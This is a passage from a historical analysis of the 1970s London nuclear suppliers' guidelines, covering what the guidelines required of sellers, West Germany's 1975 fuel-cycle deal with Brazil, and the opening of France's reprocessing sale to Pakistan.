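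The Soviet Union was not yet a major exporter, so it had less to lose from restraint than France did. As a sponsor of the NPT, it also did not object to the treaty's safeguards, and full-scope safeguards would mainly have constrained its competitors.

The Soviet Union had a particular interest in West Germany. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that Gromyko raised West Germany's agreement with Brazil when he met Kissinger in Geneva in July 1975. If Nuti is right that Moscow feared a West German bomb above all, the London meetings would have appealed to it because they gave Moscow a say in what West Germany exported. This is an inference from Western records, but it fits Soviet conduct in the group. In 1977 Soviet officials planned to denounce France and West Germany together for blocking stricter rules.

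### The agreement of November 1975

The seven reached agreement on 5 November 1975, at their fourth meeting. The summary of a British file, *Pages 7-14 from FCO 66759* (2023), describes the negotiations as prolonged and delicate, with concessions by the United States, Britain, Canada and France. Britain had attempted a last compromise on full-scope safeguards, but nobody accepted it. France agreed only that the group could consider the question again. The Americans gave up their demand that suppliers take part in running the enrichment and reprocessing plants they sold, and the others agreed only to encourage such participation.

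The suppliers also had smaller disputes about which buyers the rules should cover. Japan and Canada wanted the guidelines to apply to exports to all states, according to *Pages 44-47 from FCO 66758* (2023). The nuclear-weapon states had reasons to resist. One of Britain's stated aims was to protect its status as a nuclear-weapon state, and the final text applied only to exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. France approved the text around 28 November, after asking for confirmation that it would apply equally to buyers inside and outside the NPT. That let French officials present it as non-discriminatory. On 1 and 2 December, a working group under the American official Charles Van Doren agreed the trigger list. Its members also agreed that no supplier should use its consent rights to gain a commercial advantage, as *Page 30 from FCO 66759* (2023) records.

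Vest told Kissinger in January 1976 that the agreement closed many loopholes in earlier supply agreements and put France and West Germany on record as favouring restraint. But he said it could not stop a country from developing its own technology.

The London principles did not stop sales already under way. In March 1976 Sauvagnargues wrote to Kissinger that France's planned reprocessing sale to Pakistan was in keeping with them, according to the State Department's *France, 1973–1976*. He saw no reason not to sign that week. The principles called for restraint without defining it, so they gave Kissinger little basis for a reply.

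### From seven members to fifteen

The founders had always meant to admit others. Britain wanted the Netherlands to join early, because the two countries and West Germany were partners in the enrichment consortium Urenco. The Americans feared that newcomers would reopen settled questions, and that the Dutch might insist on selling enrichment technology only to NPT members, a condition France would reject. The seven therefore finished their text before admitting anyone else.

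In November 1975 the seven exporters decided to seek new members among actual or potential suppliers that had asked to join and would probably accept the group's aims. They considered Australia but left it out because inviting one uranium seller would have meant inviting South Africa, Niger and Gabon too. Five countries had joined by the June 1976 meeting, according to *George Vest to the Secretary of State, 'London Nuclear Suppliers Meeting'* (Vest, 1976). By the end of that year, Belgium, Czechoslovakia, East Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden had joined. Switzerland waited until it had ratified the NPT and became the fifteenth member in April 1977. The group also discussed inviting developing countries that bought nuclear goods, possibly even India and Pakistan, but made no decision.

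Secrecy had meanwhile become a problem. In October 1975 the *Financial Times* reported from Washington on the state of the talks. A British official told the Americans that he deplored the article because it might endanger French cooperation. Nobody at their meeting knew who had talked to the newspaper. More leaks followed, and governments also needed to tell their own industries what the rules were. Even so, in November 1976 the members preferred to wait until after their next meeting to publish them.

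American officials worried both about publishing the guidelines and about keeping them secret. The State Department (1977) told its Paris embassy on 15 September 1977 that it would not agree to publication the following week, since the guidelines might irritate the states that found them objectionable. It also disliked publishing guidelines without full-scope safeguards, but it gave way within days. In an assessment of 23 September, the State Department (1977) saw some merit in answering the charge that the group was a "secret cartel", because outsiders might imagine its rules to be stricter than they were. Congress had criticised the secrecy, and the Dutch and Swedes were uneasy about it. A British minister told Parliament in November that the group would soon send its guidelines to the IAEA (Hansard's *HC Deb 09 November 1977 vol 938 c143W* (1977)), and the agency published them in February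 1978.

### Why the meetings stopped

President Carter, who took office in January 1977, reversed Kissinger's policy and pressed the group to adopt full-scope safeguards. Britain and the Soviet Union put forward a joint draft at the meeting of 28 and 29 April. Most delegations supported it, but France did not, according to *Pages 11-12 from FCO 66912* (2023). The members put off a decision. A disappointed official suggested finding out promptly whether France would ever agree and, if not, making only editorial changes, according to the same British file (*Pages 13-14 from FCO 66912* (2023)). The official thought Switzerland, Italy, West Germany and Japan might also object even if France agreed, so French resistance may have let other doubtful governments stay quiet.

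The last full meeting of the decade took place in London on 20 and 21 September 1977. Burr writes that the group stopped meeting in 1978 because its members disagreed about the next steps, above all full-scope safeguards. Stewart also sees France's refusal as the root cause, but sees a deliberate American choice as well. Carter cared most about reprocessing and had launched the International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Evaluation (INFCE), a study open to buyers as well as sellers, to deal with it. Joseph Nye, the official in charge of Carter's non-proliferation policy, told Stewart in 2015 that INFCE had put off the full-scope question indefinitely.

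The telegrams of September 1977 do not show that intention. Nye himself approved the telegram of 15 September, in which Washington told France that INFCE would be an "inappropriate and ineffective vehicle" for the group's work and that the meetings should continue. France argued that the group had achieved its aims and should stop meeting, and West Germany agreed. The Soviet delegation was threatening to walk out because it considered the group hopeless. American officials went to London chiefly to prevent a break-up. They obtained French consent to another meeting in 1978, "as necessary", and a working group on overlapping controls that would report to that meeting.

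The change came later than Stewart's dates suggest. He places France's statement that it would oppose further meetings in June 1977, but June 1978 is much more likely. The British record he quotes refers to "the published guidelines", which were not public until February 1978. The record also comes from a British file for 1978, as does Nye's report of opposition to meeting before INFCE finished.

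The working group met on 31 May and 1 June 1978. At about the same time, French officials told Britain that they saw no need for a full meeting in the autumn but would not block one if there was general support for it. They feared that developing countries would again accuse the suppliers of ganging up. By the end of June they opposed a meeting. Britain and the Soviet Union were still discussing a ban on new supplies to countries with uninspected facilities (*Pages 21-25 from FCO 66/1098* (2023)), and according to Stewart, West Germany also wanted to keep meeting. But the United States, with INFCE under way and an NPT review conference due in 1980, no longer pressed for a meeting. Burr is therefore right about what divided the group, and Stewart is right about why the Americans let it lapse, if their decision is dated to 1978. The guidelines required unanimous consent for any amendment, so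 a meeting held over French objections could not have changed them.

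## What did the London Guidelines require of a seller?

The fifteen suppliers adopted the final text of the London Guidelines on 21 September 1977. The IAEA's *Communication Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978), usually known as INFCIRC/254, contains sixteen paragraphs of rules, a trigger list and an annex on guarding nuclear material. The rules cover sales for peaceful purposes to non-nuclear-weapon states. According to the State Department, West Germany tried unsuccessfully to change that limit at the September meeting because it feared how the public and parliament would react to a text that seemed to widen the NPT's distinction between nuclear-weapon states and the rest.

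### Conditions for every listed item

Before exporting anything on the trigger list, the seller should obtain a formal promise from the buyer's government not to use it for any nuclear explosive device. Under the Zangger rules, the seller only had to state this as a condition of sale, and only to buyers outside the NPT. The London rules applied to buyers inside the treaty as well.

The item must also be under IAEA safeguards. The guidelines base the duration of these safeguards on GOV/1621, an agency memorandum that the journalist Siddharth Varadarajan posted online (*Gov/1621*, 2008). The memorandum was meant to stop safeguards from lapsing while the goods were still in use. When a safeguards agreement ends, the parties can no longer add to the inventory of inspected items, but inspectors keep their rights over everything already on it. They can keep inspecting a reactor until it is no longer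 usable, and its plutonium until the agency releases it from safeguards. A supplier may make exceptions to the safeguards rule only after consulting the other suppliers.

The seller and buyer must agree on how well the buyer will guard the goods. The annex sorts nuclear material into three categories. Two kilograms of separated plutonium fall into the strictest category, which requires guards, a highly protected area open only to people of proven trustworthiness, and constant escorts during transport. Fresh fuel for an ordinary power reactor needs little more than an area with controlled access.

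Unlike the rest of the rules, these levels of protection apply to all states, so the suppliers also had to act on them at home. Britain exchanged notes about protection with several members of the group that bought nuclear material from it. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Proposed Response to State Department Letter on Protection* (1978) concerns a reply its staff drafted to the State Department about smaller quantities of nuclear material held in the country.

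A buyer must obtain the same promises from the next owner if it passes on a listed item or exports listed goods that it made with the supplier's equipment or technology.

### Restraint on sensitive technology

Suppliers "should exercise restraint" in transferring sensitive plants, sensitive technology and weapons-usable material. The guidelines do not define restraint or set any test of the buyer's need, region or treaty membership. A supplier that decides to sell an enrichment or reprocessing plant should encourage the buyer to accept supplier involvement or multinational participation instead of a purely national plant, but it can still deliver the plant if the buyer declines.

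In March 1976, Kissinger asked France to help persuade Pakistan to cancel its order for a reprocessing plant, or at least to delay the sale. In his letter, reproduced in the State Department's *Telegram 59655 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France*, he argued that Pakistan had no economic need for so much plutonium and might one day renounce its safeguards. He invited France to join "an act of leadership", but did not claim that the sale would break the London principles.

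The wording on enrichment is firmer. The buyer should agree that neither the imported plant nor any plant based on its technology will produce uranium enriched above 20 per cent without the supplier's consent, and the IAEA should be told of that consent. Uranium enriched below 20 per cent is impractical for a bomb, so the limit keeps the plant's declared product out of weapons use. But enriching uranium to 20 per cent takes roughly nine-tenths of the separation work needed to reach 90 per cent, so a buyer that broke its promise could do the rest quickly.

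Reprocessing has no comparable threshold, because a weapons designer can use the separated plutonium without further enrichment. The suppliers relied instead on consent rights. The buyer needed the seller's consent before passing on weapons-usable material, heavy water, or sensitive plants and their main components or technology. But suppliers were only expected to "endeavour", "whenever appropriate and practicable", to obtain a say in how the buyer itself reprocessed, stored and used plutonium.

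### How the rules reached know-how

The NPT had a gap on know-how, which the London Club addressed by requiring safeguards on whatever the buyer built with that know-how. Any enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plant that used transferred technology had to meet the same conditions as an imported one. The guidelines defined technology as technical data in physical form, such as drawings, that the supplying country had designated as important, excluding anything already public.

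A buyer could deny that its new plant used technology from the imported one, and disproving this might require comparing designs that the buyer kept secret. The suppliers therefore agreed on a "conclusive presumption". If a plant of the same type starts up within an agreed period, it counts as using the transferred technology, even if there is evidence that the buyer designed it alone. The period must last at least 20 years from when the imported plant first operates. If the supplier sold only drawings, the period starts when the buyer first operates a plant of that type built after the sale.

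When the period ends, safeguards remain on the plants already covered. The buyer, or the supplier after consulting the buyer, can still identify a later plant as a copy, but by then the two may disagree about the facts.

Two plants are of the same type if they use the same basic process. After the sale of a centrifuge plant, the presumption therefore applies to every other centrifuge plant in the buyer's country that starts up within the period. A country that bought a jet-nozzle plant, which separates isotopes by forcing gas at high speed around a curve, could build centrifuges without triggering the presumption. A buyer of a reprocessing plant would find it much harder to avoid the presumption by switching processes, since nearly all reprocessing plants use solvent extraction, in which an organic liquid draws uranium and plutonium out of the dissolved fuel.

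France had accepted a rule of this kind before the guidelines were public. The IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement of 18 March 1976* (1976) covers the reprocessing plant that France was selling to Pakistan and any other reprocessing plant based on French information. Any solvent-extraction plant that Pakistan built within a period to be agreed with France would automatically count as based on that information. If a copy appeared after the agreement had ended, the agreement would come back into force at once. Pakistan also renounced any military use, which was a broader commitment than the guidelines' ban on nuclear explosives.

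France's next such agreement went further than the London guidelines in another way. The guidelines did not cover the technology of the power reactors South Africa was buying from France, but under *France-International Atomic Energy Agency-South Africa* (1977), transferred technological information triggers safeguards.

Under the guidelines, a country that learned to build reactors from an imported one could run its copies without inspection, provided it fuelled them with its own uranium. The guidelines required the seller only to "exercise prudence" about that risk. The buyer would have to attach the London conditions to a copy it exported, but not to one it ran at home.

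The presumption also applies only if a supplier has transferred something. Stewart recounts that A. Q. Khan, who later ran Pakistan's enrichment programme, gave the country Urenco's centrifuge designs in 1974. No government had sold Pakistan those designs, so none had obtained an undertaking about copies.

### What the suppliers added to the trigger list

The November 1975 guidelines came with a two-page list based on the Zangger Committee's, according to the archive's summary of *Memorandum from George S. Springsteen, Executive Secretary* (1975). Most of the 1978 list repeats the 1975 one word for word.

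| Item | Zangger list, 1974 | London list, 1978 |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium, thorium and plutonium | Above small yearly quantities | Same |
| Reactors | Those designed to make more than 100 grams of plutonium a year | Same |
| Reactor parts | Pressure vessels and tubes, fuelling machines, control rods, pumps for liquid-metal coolant | Same |
| Zirconium tubes for reactors | Over 500 kg | Over 500 kg a year |
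| Heavy water | Over 200 kg of deuterium a year to one country | Same |
| Nuclear-grade graphite | Over 30 tonnes a year to one country | Same |
| Fuel-making plants | Listed | Same |
| Reprocessing | Plants, and "only two" kinds of equipment: fuel choppers and dissolving tanks | Same plants and equipment, without "only two" |
| Enrichment equipment | "Major items", none named | Seven kinds named, including diffusion barriers, centrifuge assemblies and jet-nozzle units |
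| Heavy-water plants and their equipment | Not listed | Added |
| Technology for sensitive plants | Not covered | Added |

Naming the enrichment equipment probably mattered more than it looks. The old wording covered centrifuges, but each government had to decide what counted as a major item, and they could disagree. The Zangger Committee later added heavy-water plants to its own list, according to VERTIC's *Export control over nuclear and other radioactive material*.

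### Two sales to the same buyer

Suppose a country outside the NPT has a small research reactor that it built itself and does not let anyone inspect. It orders a large power reactor from a foreign supplier and, a few years later, a solvent-extraction reprocessing plant from the same supplier.

| Step | Power reactor | Reprocessing plant |
|---|---|---|
| Promise of no nuclear explosives | Mandatory | Mandatory |
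| Safeguards on the plant and its nuclear material | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Agreed physical protection | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Same conditions if the buyer resells | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Seller's consent to resale | Not required | Mandatory |
| Safeguards on copies | Not required | Mandatory |
| Seller's say over reprocessing and storing plutonium | Seller should try to obtain it | Seller should try to obtain it |
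| Supplier or multinational participation | Not mentioned | Seller should encourage it |
| Holding back from the sale itself | Prudence | Restraint |
| Safeguards on the buyer's other plants | Not required | Not required, except copies |

Each year about 200 kilograms of plutonium build up in the reactor's spent fuel, where inspectors can account for it. If the seller did not obtain the right to approve reprocessing, the buyer may reprocess that fuel without the seller's permission, as long as the plutonium stays under safeguards.

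When the second order arrives, the supplier has to decide what restraint means. It may refuse, or it may suggest a multinational plant, hear that the buyer wants its own, and sign the contract. A plant big enough to reprocess all the reactor's spent fuel would separate enough plutonium each year for about 25 bombs, at 8 kilograms each. Both governments would be complying with the guidelines even if the buyer kept that plutonium in a national store, provided it had guards and regular inspections.

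If the imported plant starts up in 1985 and the buyer opens a second solvent-extraction plant in 2000, inspectors must be able to enter the second plant too, whoever designed it. But the presumption does not cover a small plant that the buyer was already running before it placed the order, so the buyer can go on separating plutonium from the research reactor there without inspectors present.

### Letters in place of a treaty

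"Mandatory" in this example means that a supplier following the guidelines would not sell without the condition. No treaty required suppliers to follow them. On 11 January 1978, each of the fifteen governments wrote separately to the head of the IAEA that it had "decided" to follow the attached principles. One stated reason was that suppliers should not compete for orders by offering easier safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *What are the NSG Guidelines?* confirms that the guidelines are not legally binding and that participating governments apply them through national legislation, so an exporting company is bound only by its own country's law.

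The Zangger Committee had used the same method. The method suited France, which could adopt the policy without accepting any obligation under the NPT. It also let other governments adopt the rules by writing to the IAEA, as Finland did in 1980, according to the IAEA's *Communications Received from Certain Member States Regarding Guidelines for the Export* (1978).

Some governments also used their separate letters to state reservations. Belgium, Japan and Switzerland wrote that they could not yet fully apply the rules on technology because they lacked the necessary laws. Italy declared that the guidelines could not limit its rights and obligations under Article IV of the NPT, which promises cooperation to buyers. Canada reserved the right to apply further principles of its own.

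Czechoslovakia and Poland went furthest, announcing they would supply listed items only to non-nuclear-weapon states with full-scope safeguards. The Soviet Union called such safeguards a necessary condition for effective control but promised only to keep seeking agreement on them.

### What the guidelines left out

The common text did not require full-scope safeguards until the 1990s. Paragraph 5 commits suppliers to reconsider their safeguards requirements jointly "whenever appropriate". The State Department had wanted a deadline for that review, but France refused because it did not want to stand alone at another meeting.

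The trigger list also left out dual-use items. Stewart quotes a British official of the period as saying that treating every such export as suspect would badly hurt British exporters, but accepting any reasonable explanation would let some goods go astray. The guidelines contained no advice on how to strike that balance, and the group did not adopt a dual-use list until 1992.

The guidelines created no secretariat and set no timetable for meetings. Britain had suggested in 1975 that the group set up a working body in Vienna, where the IAEA could take part, but the guidelines provide only for consultation through "regular channels". Tadeusz Strulak, a Polish diplomat who had attended the London meetings and chaired the group in 1992, writes in *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (1993) that suppliers hardly used these channels, apart from occasional bilateral contacts about sensitive cases. He also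 points out that the London list stayed unchanged through the 1980s while the Zangger Committee kept refining its own. When Britain wanted common controls on centrifuge components in 1981, it took the proposal to the Zangger Committee.

The guidelines also set no penalty for a buyer that explodes a nuclear device or breaks its safeguards agreement. The suppliers should consult promptly, and until they finish, none should undermine measures that another has taken, for example by supplying a buyer that another has cut off. They should then agree on a response, which "could include" ending nuclear supplies. The United States had wanted stronger wording. The guidelines provide no sanction for a supplier that ignores them, and the other suppliers could only protest or start selling on the same terms.

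## Why did West Germany sell Brazil a complete fuel cycle?

Six days after the London Club first met, the West German cabinet approved the sale of reactors, an enrichment plant and a reprocessing plant to Brazil, which had refused to join the NPT. This was the kind of sale that worried the other suppliers. West Germany joined the treaty three days later, on 2 May 1975, according to a research paper for the Bundestag, the German parliament. According to the National Security Archive, the suppliers left existing deals like this one to bilateral talks, so the United States had to argue its case with West Germany directly.

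### What the two governments signed

The two foreign ministers signed the agreement in Bonn on 27 June 1975. It provided for up to eight light-water reactors of about 1,300 megawatts each over 15 years, of which Brazil ordered two at first. German and Brazilian companies would look for uranium together, and West Germany would supply plants for making fuel, enriching uranium and, on a pilot scale, reprocessing spent fuel. The enrichment plant would use the jet-nozzle process, which its German developers had tried only in a pilot plant. Hilfrich (2014), in *Roots of animosity*, calls this the first agreement to give a developing country the full nuclear fuel cycle.

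*From Bonn with love* (Bandarra, 2021) puts the deal's long-run value at about 12 billion marks, which made it the largest single export deal in German history. The actual price depended on how many reactors Brazil ordered, and *Atoms for Brazil, dangers for all* (Gall, 1976) gave a range of $2 billion to $8 billion for the reactors. Five big German banks lent $1 billion for the first two, half of it through a state development bank at 7.25 per cent, and Bonn carried the whole financial risk. Brazil set up a state company, Nuclebras, to run the programme through joint ventures with German firms. Nuclebras would also pay to develop the jet-nozzle process to industrial scale.

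### Orders for one side, fuel for the other

Kraftwerk Union and its suppliers needed foreign orders to survive. Peter Hermes, the Foreign Office official who negotiated the deal, said that domestic demand made up only 40 per cent of the nuclear industry's business. According to Gall, the Brazilian contracts secured 13,000 jobs at Kraftwerk Union and gave work to some 300 other firms.

Bandarra concludes that Bonn's motives were mostly domestic. When Helmut Schmidt became chancellor in May 1974, he inherited an economic crisis and discontented trade unions. His government expected the deal with Brazil to create more than 100,000 jobs over 15 years. Protesters had also begun to obstruct new reactors in West Germany, notably at Wyhl in the south-west. The historian William Glenn Gray, whom Bandarra quotes, thinks this made government and industry more determined to export, because they expected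 less public resistance in countries like Spain or Iran.

West Germany also wanted uranium. It planned to raise nuclear power from 7 per cent of its electricity in 1974 to 45 per cent in 1985, and it had no significant uranium of its own. Bonn therefore gambled on exploration in Brazil, paying 80 per cent of the German geologists' expenses. Reports in mid-1975 described a find of 50,000 tons of ore in the state of Goiás, but an official estimate two months later put it at 1,500 tons.

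Brazil turned to West Germany largely because American fuel supplies had become uncertain. The American enrichment cutback of 1974 had left fuel contracts for 45 foreign reactors conditional, including two in Brazil and ten in West Germany. Westinghouse was then building Brazil's first power reactor, Angra 1, and hoped to sell it more. A company spokesman said that talks on further reactors stopped when Brazil could not get firm fuel contracts, though Gall doubts that Westinghouse was as sure of those orders as it claimed. According to Hilfrich, Brazil also turned to West Germany because Washington did not allow Westinghouse to sell the sensitive plants. The two explanations are compatible, since Brazil now wanted its own enrichment plant and no American company could sell it one.

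Brazil had military reasons as well. The U.S. *Telegram 5292 From the Embassy in Brazil to the Department of State* lists future energy needs, hopes for a nuclear industry and "the attraction of an explosives option". For a decade the military government had insisted on its right to carry out "peaceful" nuclear explosions. Joining the NPT would have ended that right and opened every Brazilian plant to inspectors. Wrobel's study of the nuclear programme accepts that it had a military side but concludes that its main purpose was peaceful, which would have done little to reassure other suppliers.

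Brazil would have preferred centrifuges, but West Germany could not sell them without the consent of its Urenco partners, Britain and the Netherlands, and both refused. Britain lodged a fairly strong diplomatic protest in April 1975. That left the jet-nozzle process. Hermes saw this as an advantage because he thought the process was too inefficient for Brazil to misuse easily. Bandarra considers that argument flawed, since South Africa later made bombs with the help of nozzle technology.

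### What Ford and Kissinger obtained

In early March 1975 Fred Iklé, the head of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, asked the German embassy for a delay until the suppliers had agreed on common rules. Hermes replied that West Germany might lose the order without helping non-proliferation at all, and that the Americans might take it instead. Kissinger disagreed with Hermes about much else, but he also feared that another supplier, France, would step in if the Germans withdrew.

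The Americans then pressed for stronger safeguards, and Bonn persuaded a reluctant Brazil to accept them. Under an agreement signed with the IAEA in February 1976, safeguards would cover the German-supplied plants for their whole useful life. They would also cover Brazilian copies, under the twenty-year rule that the London Club later adopted for all sensitive technology. Gall describes these as the first "knowhow" safeguards, but adds that nobody seemed to know how inspectors would apply them. A semi-official commentary in the Brazilian press was already suggesting that Brazilians who learned the jet-nozzle process might develop their own technology.

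Kissinger asked for little more at that stage. When German leaders visited Washington in mid-June, President Ford did not mention Brazil, and Kissinger mainly discussed how to present the deal to the press. Congress was angrier. Senator John Pastore complained that the United States kept troops in Europe to satisfy the Germans, who were now giving Brazil the means to make a bomb.

Schmidt later claimed publicly that the American government had never protested, and his ambassador had to tell him this was wrong. Hermes wrote in his memoirs that he knew of no official American criticism under Ford, though he was present in May 1976 when Kissinger raised doubts about German exports. Hilfrich judges that the West German government misread some mixed signals but mostly wanted the sale and dismissed the criticism.

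Some German officials made the same objections as the Americans. Hellmuth Roth, the Foreign Office's disarmament specialist, warned in two memoranda that the safeguards were inadequate. In the second, he called the claim that the deal served non-proliferation a "self-delusion". Foreign Minister Hans-Dietrich Genscher wrote on this memorandum that he wanted consultations, but none took place, and in November 1975 the ministry filed it as no longer urgent.

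In 1976, with Congress and Carter's campaign pressing the issue, Kissinger asked West Germany to refrain from further sensitive exports but said he would not act against the Brazilian deal. Vest reported in June that the West Germans were uncomfortable even with a moratorium on future sales because of what it implied about Brazil. Kissinger would not go further because he thought the United States would have to coerce its allies or see its policy fail. His adviser Helmut Sonnenfeldt said that cutting off the allies' nuclear fuel would be "the death knell for NATO".

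### Carter's attempt to stop the sensitive plants

During the 1976 election campaign, Jimmy Carter promised to stop the sale of reprocessing plants to Brazil and Pakistan. In late November his running mate, Walter Mondale, confidentially asked Schmidt to do nothing before the inauguration, and Schmidt agreed. The next step was to send Brazil the blueprints for the plants, which German industry was impatient to do.

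Mondale visited Bonn in January 1977. Schmidt had asked for confidentiality, but newspapers reported that he would look for ways to change the treaty. The West German government in fact held that there was nothing to negotiate, and in February it sent Hermes, the deal's keenest defender, to Washington. The Americans offered to guarantee Brazil's supply of enriched uranium so that it would not need the sensitive plants. Hermes replied that recent American deliveries had been unreliable and that the offer would compete with Urenco, which was to supply the first fuel. Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, warned of "highly unwelcome consequences" if the blueprints went to Brazil without further consultation.

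Brazil rejected the offer too. Foreign Minister Antônio Azeredo da Silveira told President Ernesto Geisel that it would leave the country in a "permanent position of dependence". The offer was weak because it covered only half of the fuel cycle and came from the United States, whose broken promises had helped send Brazil to Germany. At a summit in London that May, Carter said it was impractical for the United States to store other countries' spent fuel, and Schmidt concluded that Washington had no full alternative to what West Germany was selling.

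The public pressure made it harder for Schmidt to give way. When Secretary of State Cyrus Vance came to Bonn on 31 March, Schmidt told him he would lose face with parliament and industry if he did not carry out the treaty. Carter was about to announce his nuclear policy and wanted a German response within three days, which Schmidt took as an ultimatum. Schmidt ordered the blueprints sent before Carter spoke on 7 April.

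Some American officials argued that the safeguards would not stop Brazil from copying German technology in other plants. They overlooked the rule on copies, although no safeguards agreement could guarantee that inspectors would find a copy that Brazil hid. Carter could have stopped the sale only by putting more pressure on an important ally than he was willing to use. Two weeks later he wrote to Schmidt suggesting that they suspend the debate.

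### Did trade bind Brazil more than denial?

West Germany defended the sale partly by citing Article IV of the NPT, which promises the exchange of nuclear technology, and partly by citing the rule that governments keep their contracts. It also argued that selling under safeguards gave suppliers more control over a buyer than refusing to sell. Brazil had stayed outside the NPT and had few obligations to accept inspections, but to get German plants it had to accept inspection of those plants and any copies of them. Genscher and Hermes argued that countries that suppliers shut out would resent the discrimination and have even less reason to cooperate.

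Schmidt told an audience in Washington that Brazil had accepted greater duties than the NPT would have imposed. Brazil's duties would last longer, because a party can leave the treaty on three months' notice, whereas the safeguards on German-supplied plants would remain. But they were narrower in scope. A treaty member must declare all its nuclear material, while Brazil could build an enrichment plant of a different type and keep inspectors out.

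Schmidt also worried less than the Americans about what might happen if the argument was wrong. In late 1977 he called the possible spread of nuclear weapons in South America "a matter for the Americans". West Germany resembled the distant middling power in the two-supplier example, which had little to lose if the buyer built a bomb.

Bonn made one large concession in mid-June 1977, when it announced that it would export no more reprocessing plants or technology. It exempted existing contracts, including the Brazilian deal, but quietly dropped its plans for similar cooperation with Iran. Hilfrich reports that some historians credit France more than the United States for this concession. France had already announced its own moratorium, and President Giscard had warned Schmidt that he did not want to become an accomplice if the technology going to Brazil proved to be of French origin. In 1978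 Britain and France urged Bonn to reconsider the Brazilian sale as well, but Genscher refused.

The Netherlands won more concessions from Brazil than Carter did. Urenco was to fuel Brazil's German reactors until the jet-nozzle plant was ready, and each of its three governments had to approve the deliveries. In December 1976 the Dutch withdrew their approval and demanded tougher conditions, arguing that even under full safeguards Brazil could use reprocessed plutonium to make a crude bomb. In 1978 the three governments agreed that Brazil would store its plutonium under West German supervision and export reprocessed material only with West German consent. The Dutch had leverage because Brazil wanted the fuel soon and could not easily replace it, and they asked for conditions on the plutonium instead of an end to the programme. Schmidt was furious, and said he would not let the Dutch parliament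 reduce his country to third-rate status.

### What Brazil built

Only one of the eight reactors, Angra 2, has run. It is on the coast west of Rio de Janeiro and began operating in 2000. Work on Angra 3 started in the 1980s and has stopped and restarted several times. Brazil never built the reprocessing plant. It began a jet-nozzle enrichment plant at Resende, but the process was too expensive to run and never reached industrial scale.

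In the late 1970s, Brazil's armed forces began their own secret nuclear programme, outside all safeguards. The navy developed centrifuges, and in 1987 President José Sarney announced that Brazil could enrich uranium. The safeguards agreement did not cover the centrifuges because they used a different process from the one West Germany had sold. If Britain and the Netherlands had let Urenco supply centrifuges in 1975, the rule on copies would have applied to the navy's machines, but Brazil would also have had a good design to copy years earlier.

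When the parallel programme became public, German critics said that Brazil had misused German technology. Bandarra answers that the civilian programme had a separate organisation and budget. Training and experience from the civilian programme could still have helped the parallel one, but they are hard to trace and would not appear in a budget. Perosa Junior, in *A política estadunidense de não proliferação nuclear e o governo Geisel*, traces the parallel programme to the dispute with Washington, whose tougher line Brazil's military government regarded as interference. Hilfrich attributes it to Brazil's failure to obtain a full fuel cycle through the German deal. On either account, safeguarded trade had not satisfied Brazil's wish for independence, and American pressure had probably strengthened that wish. Brazil accepted full-scope safeguards in the 1990s, after civilian governments had replaced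 the military and settled nuclear tensions with Argentina.

In November 2019 the Bundestag rejected a Green motion to end the agreement, according to MercoPress' *Germany and Brazil renew nuclear cooperation agreement* (2019). The article's headline forecast that Brazil's third nuclear plant would be finished by 2026. DW's *Controversial German-Brazilian nuclear agreement turns 50* (2025) reported in June 2025 that the agreement still applied, two years after Germany closed its last reactors.

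### Pressure, money or technology?

American pressure does not explain well why the programme failed. Washington objected to enrichment and reprocessing, and so did Moscow, which told Bonn that it was not against selling power plants. Pressure of this kind should have stopped the sensitive plants and left Brazil with the reactors, yet six of the eight reactors never got beyond the plans. The pressure also peaked in early 1977, when it delayed the blueprints by a few months, but the programme did not start to shrink until the end of the decade.

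The jet-nozzle plant failed for technical reasons, but these cannot explain why the other planned reactors were never completed, since Kraftwerk Union's design worked and Angra 2, which uses it, still operates.

Financial problems explain most of the rest of the deal's failure. In 1975 Brazil was the developing world's largest oil importer and was already struggling to pay for its imports. It had planned for its economy to grow by at least 7 per cent a year until 1990. Oil prices rose again in 1979, and in the early 1980s a debt crisis cut off foreign credit and ended the growth that was expected to create demand for the reactors' electricity. Brazil also had large rivers that could supply power more cheaply. Hilfrich likewise concludes that the deal failed because of financial difficulties unrelated to the dispute with Washington. Without the other six reactors, Brazil had much less use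 for a large enrichment plant and almost no use for reprocessing.

Britain and the Netherlands refused to sell Brazil centrifuges, which left it with an unproven enrichment process that failed. Admiral Othon Luiz da Silva, who had led the navy's centrifuge work, told a Brazilian parliamentary inquiry in 1990 that the United States had inspired this veto. He had reason to blame foreigners for making his work necessary, but Britain's protest in April 1975 shows that the refusal did happen. The suppliers thus did more to limit Brazil's enrichment by denying it centrifuges before the contract than Carter did by attacking the contract afterwards.

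The recent history of Angra 3 also supports the financial explanation, since no foreign campaign is holding it up. Builders stopped work in 2015 with about two-thirds of the plant complete. Feitosa (2026), in *TCU dá 240 dias para governo decidir futuro de Angra 3*, reports that Brazil has spent about 12 billion reais on the plant and would need another 23.9 billion to finish it, while leaving it idle costs about 1 billion a year. In July 2026 the national energy council backed the owner's request to two state banks to suspend payments on the plant's debts, according to Rodrigues (2026), in *CNPE reconhece interesse público em suspensão das dívidas de Angra 3*. On 21 October the federal audit court gave the government 240 days, until about mid-June 2027, to complete its studies and decide whether to finish or abandon the reactor. The energy council met again on 6 November without discussing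 the plant, as Petronotícias' *ANGRA 3 FICA DE FORA DA REUNIÃO DO CNPE* reports, and the energy minister promised a bill to reorganise the nuclear industry first.

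## Why did France sell Pakistan a reprocessing plant and then withdraw?

West Germany kept its contract with Brazil despite American protests. France signed a similar contract with Pakistan in March 1976 but abandoned it about two years later, even though France was outside the NPT and West Germany was a member.

### Selling outside the treaty

Under President Charles de Gaulle, France said in 1968 that it would behave as if it had joined the NPT. His successors, Georges Pompidou and Valéry Giscard d'Estaing, still decided nuclear exports case by case, and according to Stewart, France thought it discriminatory to tie exports to a buyer's membership of the treaty. The government wanted orders for French manufacturers and, after the 1973 oil crisis, good relations with oil producers.

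South Korea ordered a small reprocessing plant from France in 1975 and cancelled the order in January 1976. Iraq, a major oil supplier to France, bought a French research reactor that ran on highly enriched uranium, and Israel bombed it in 1981. South Africa, which kept inspectors out of its own enrichment plant, ordered two French power reactors in 1976.

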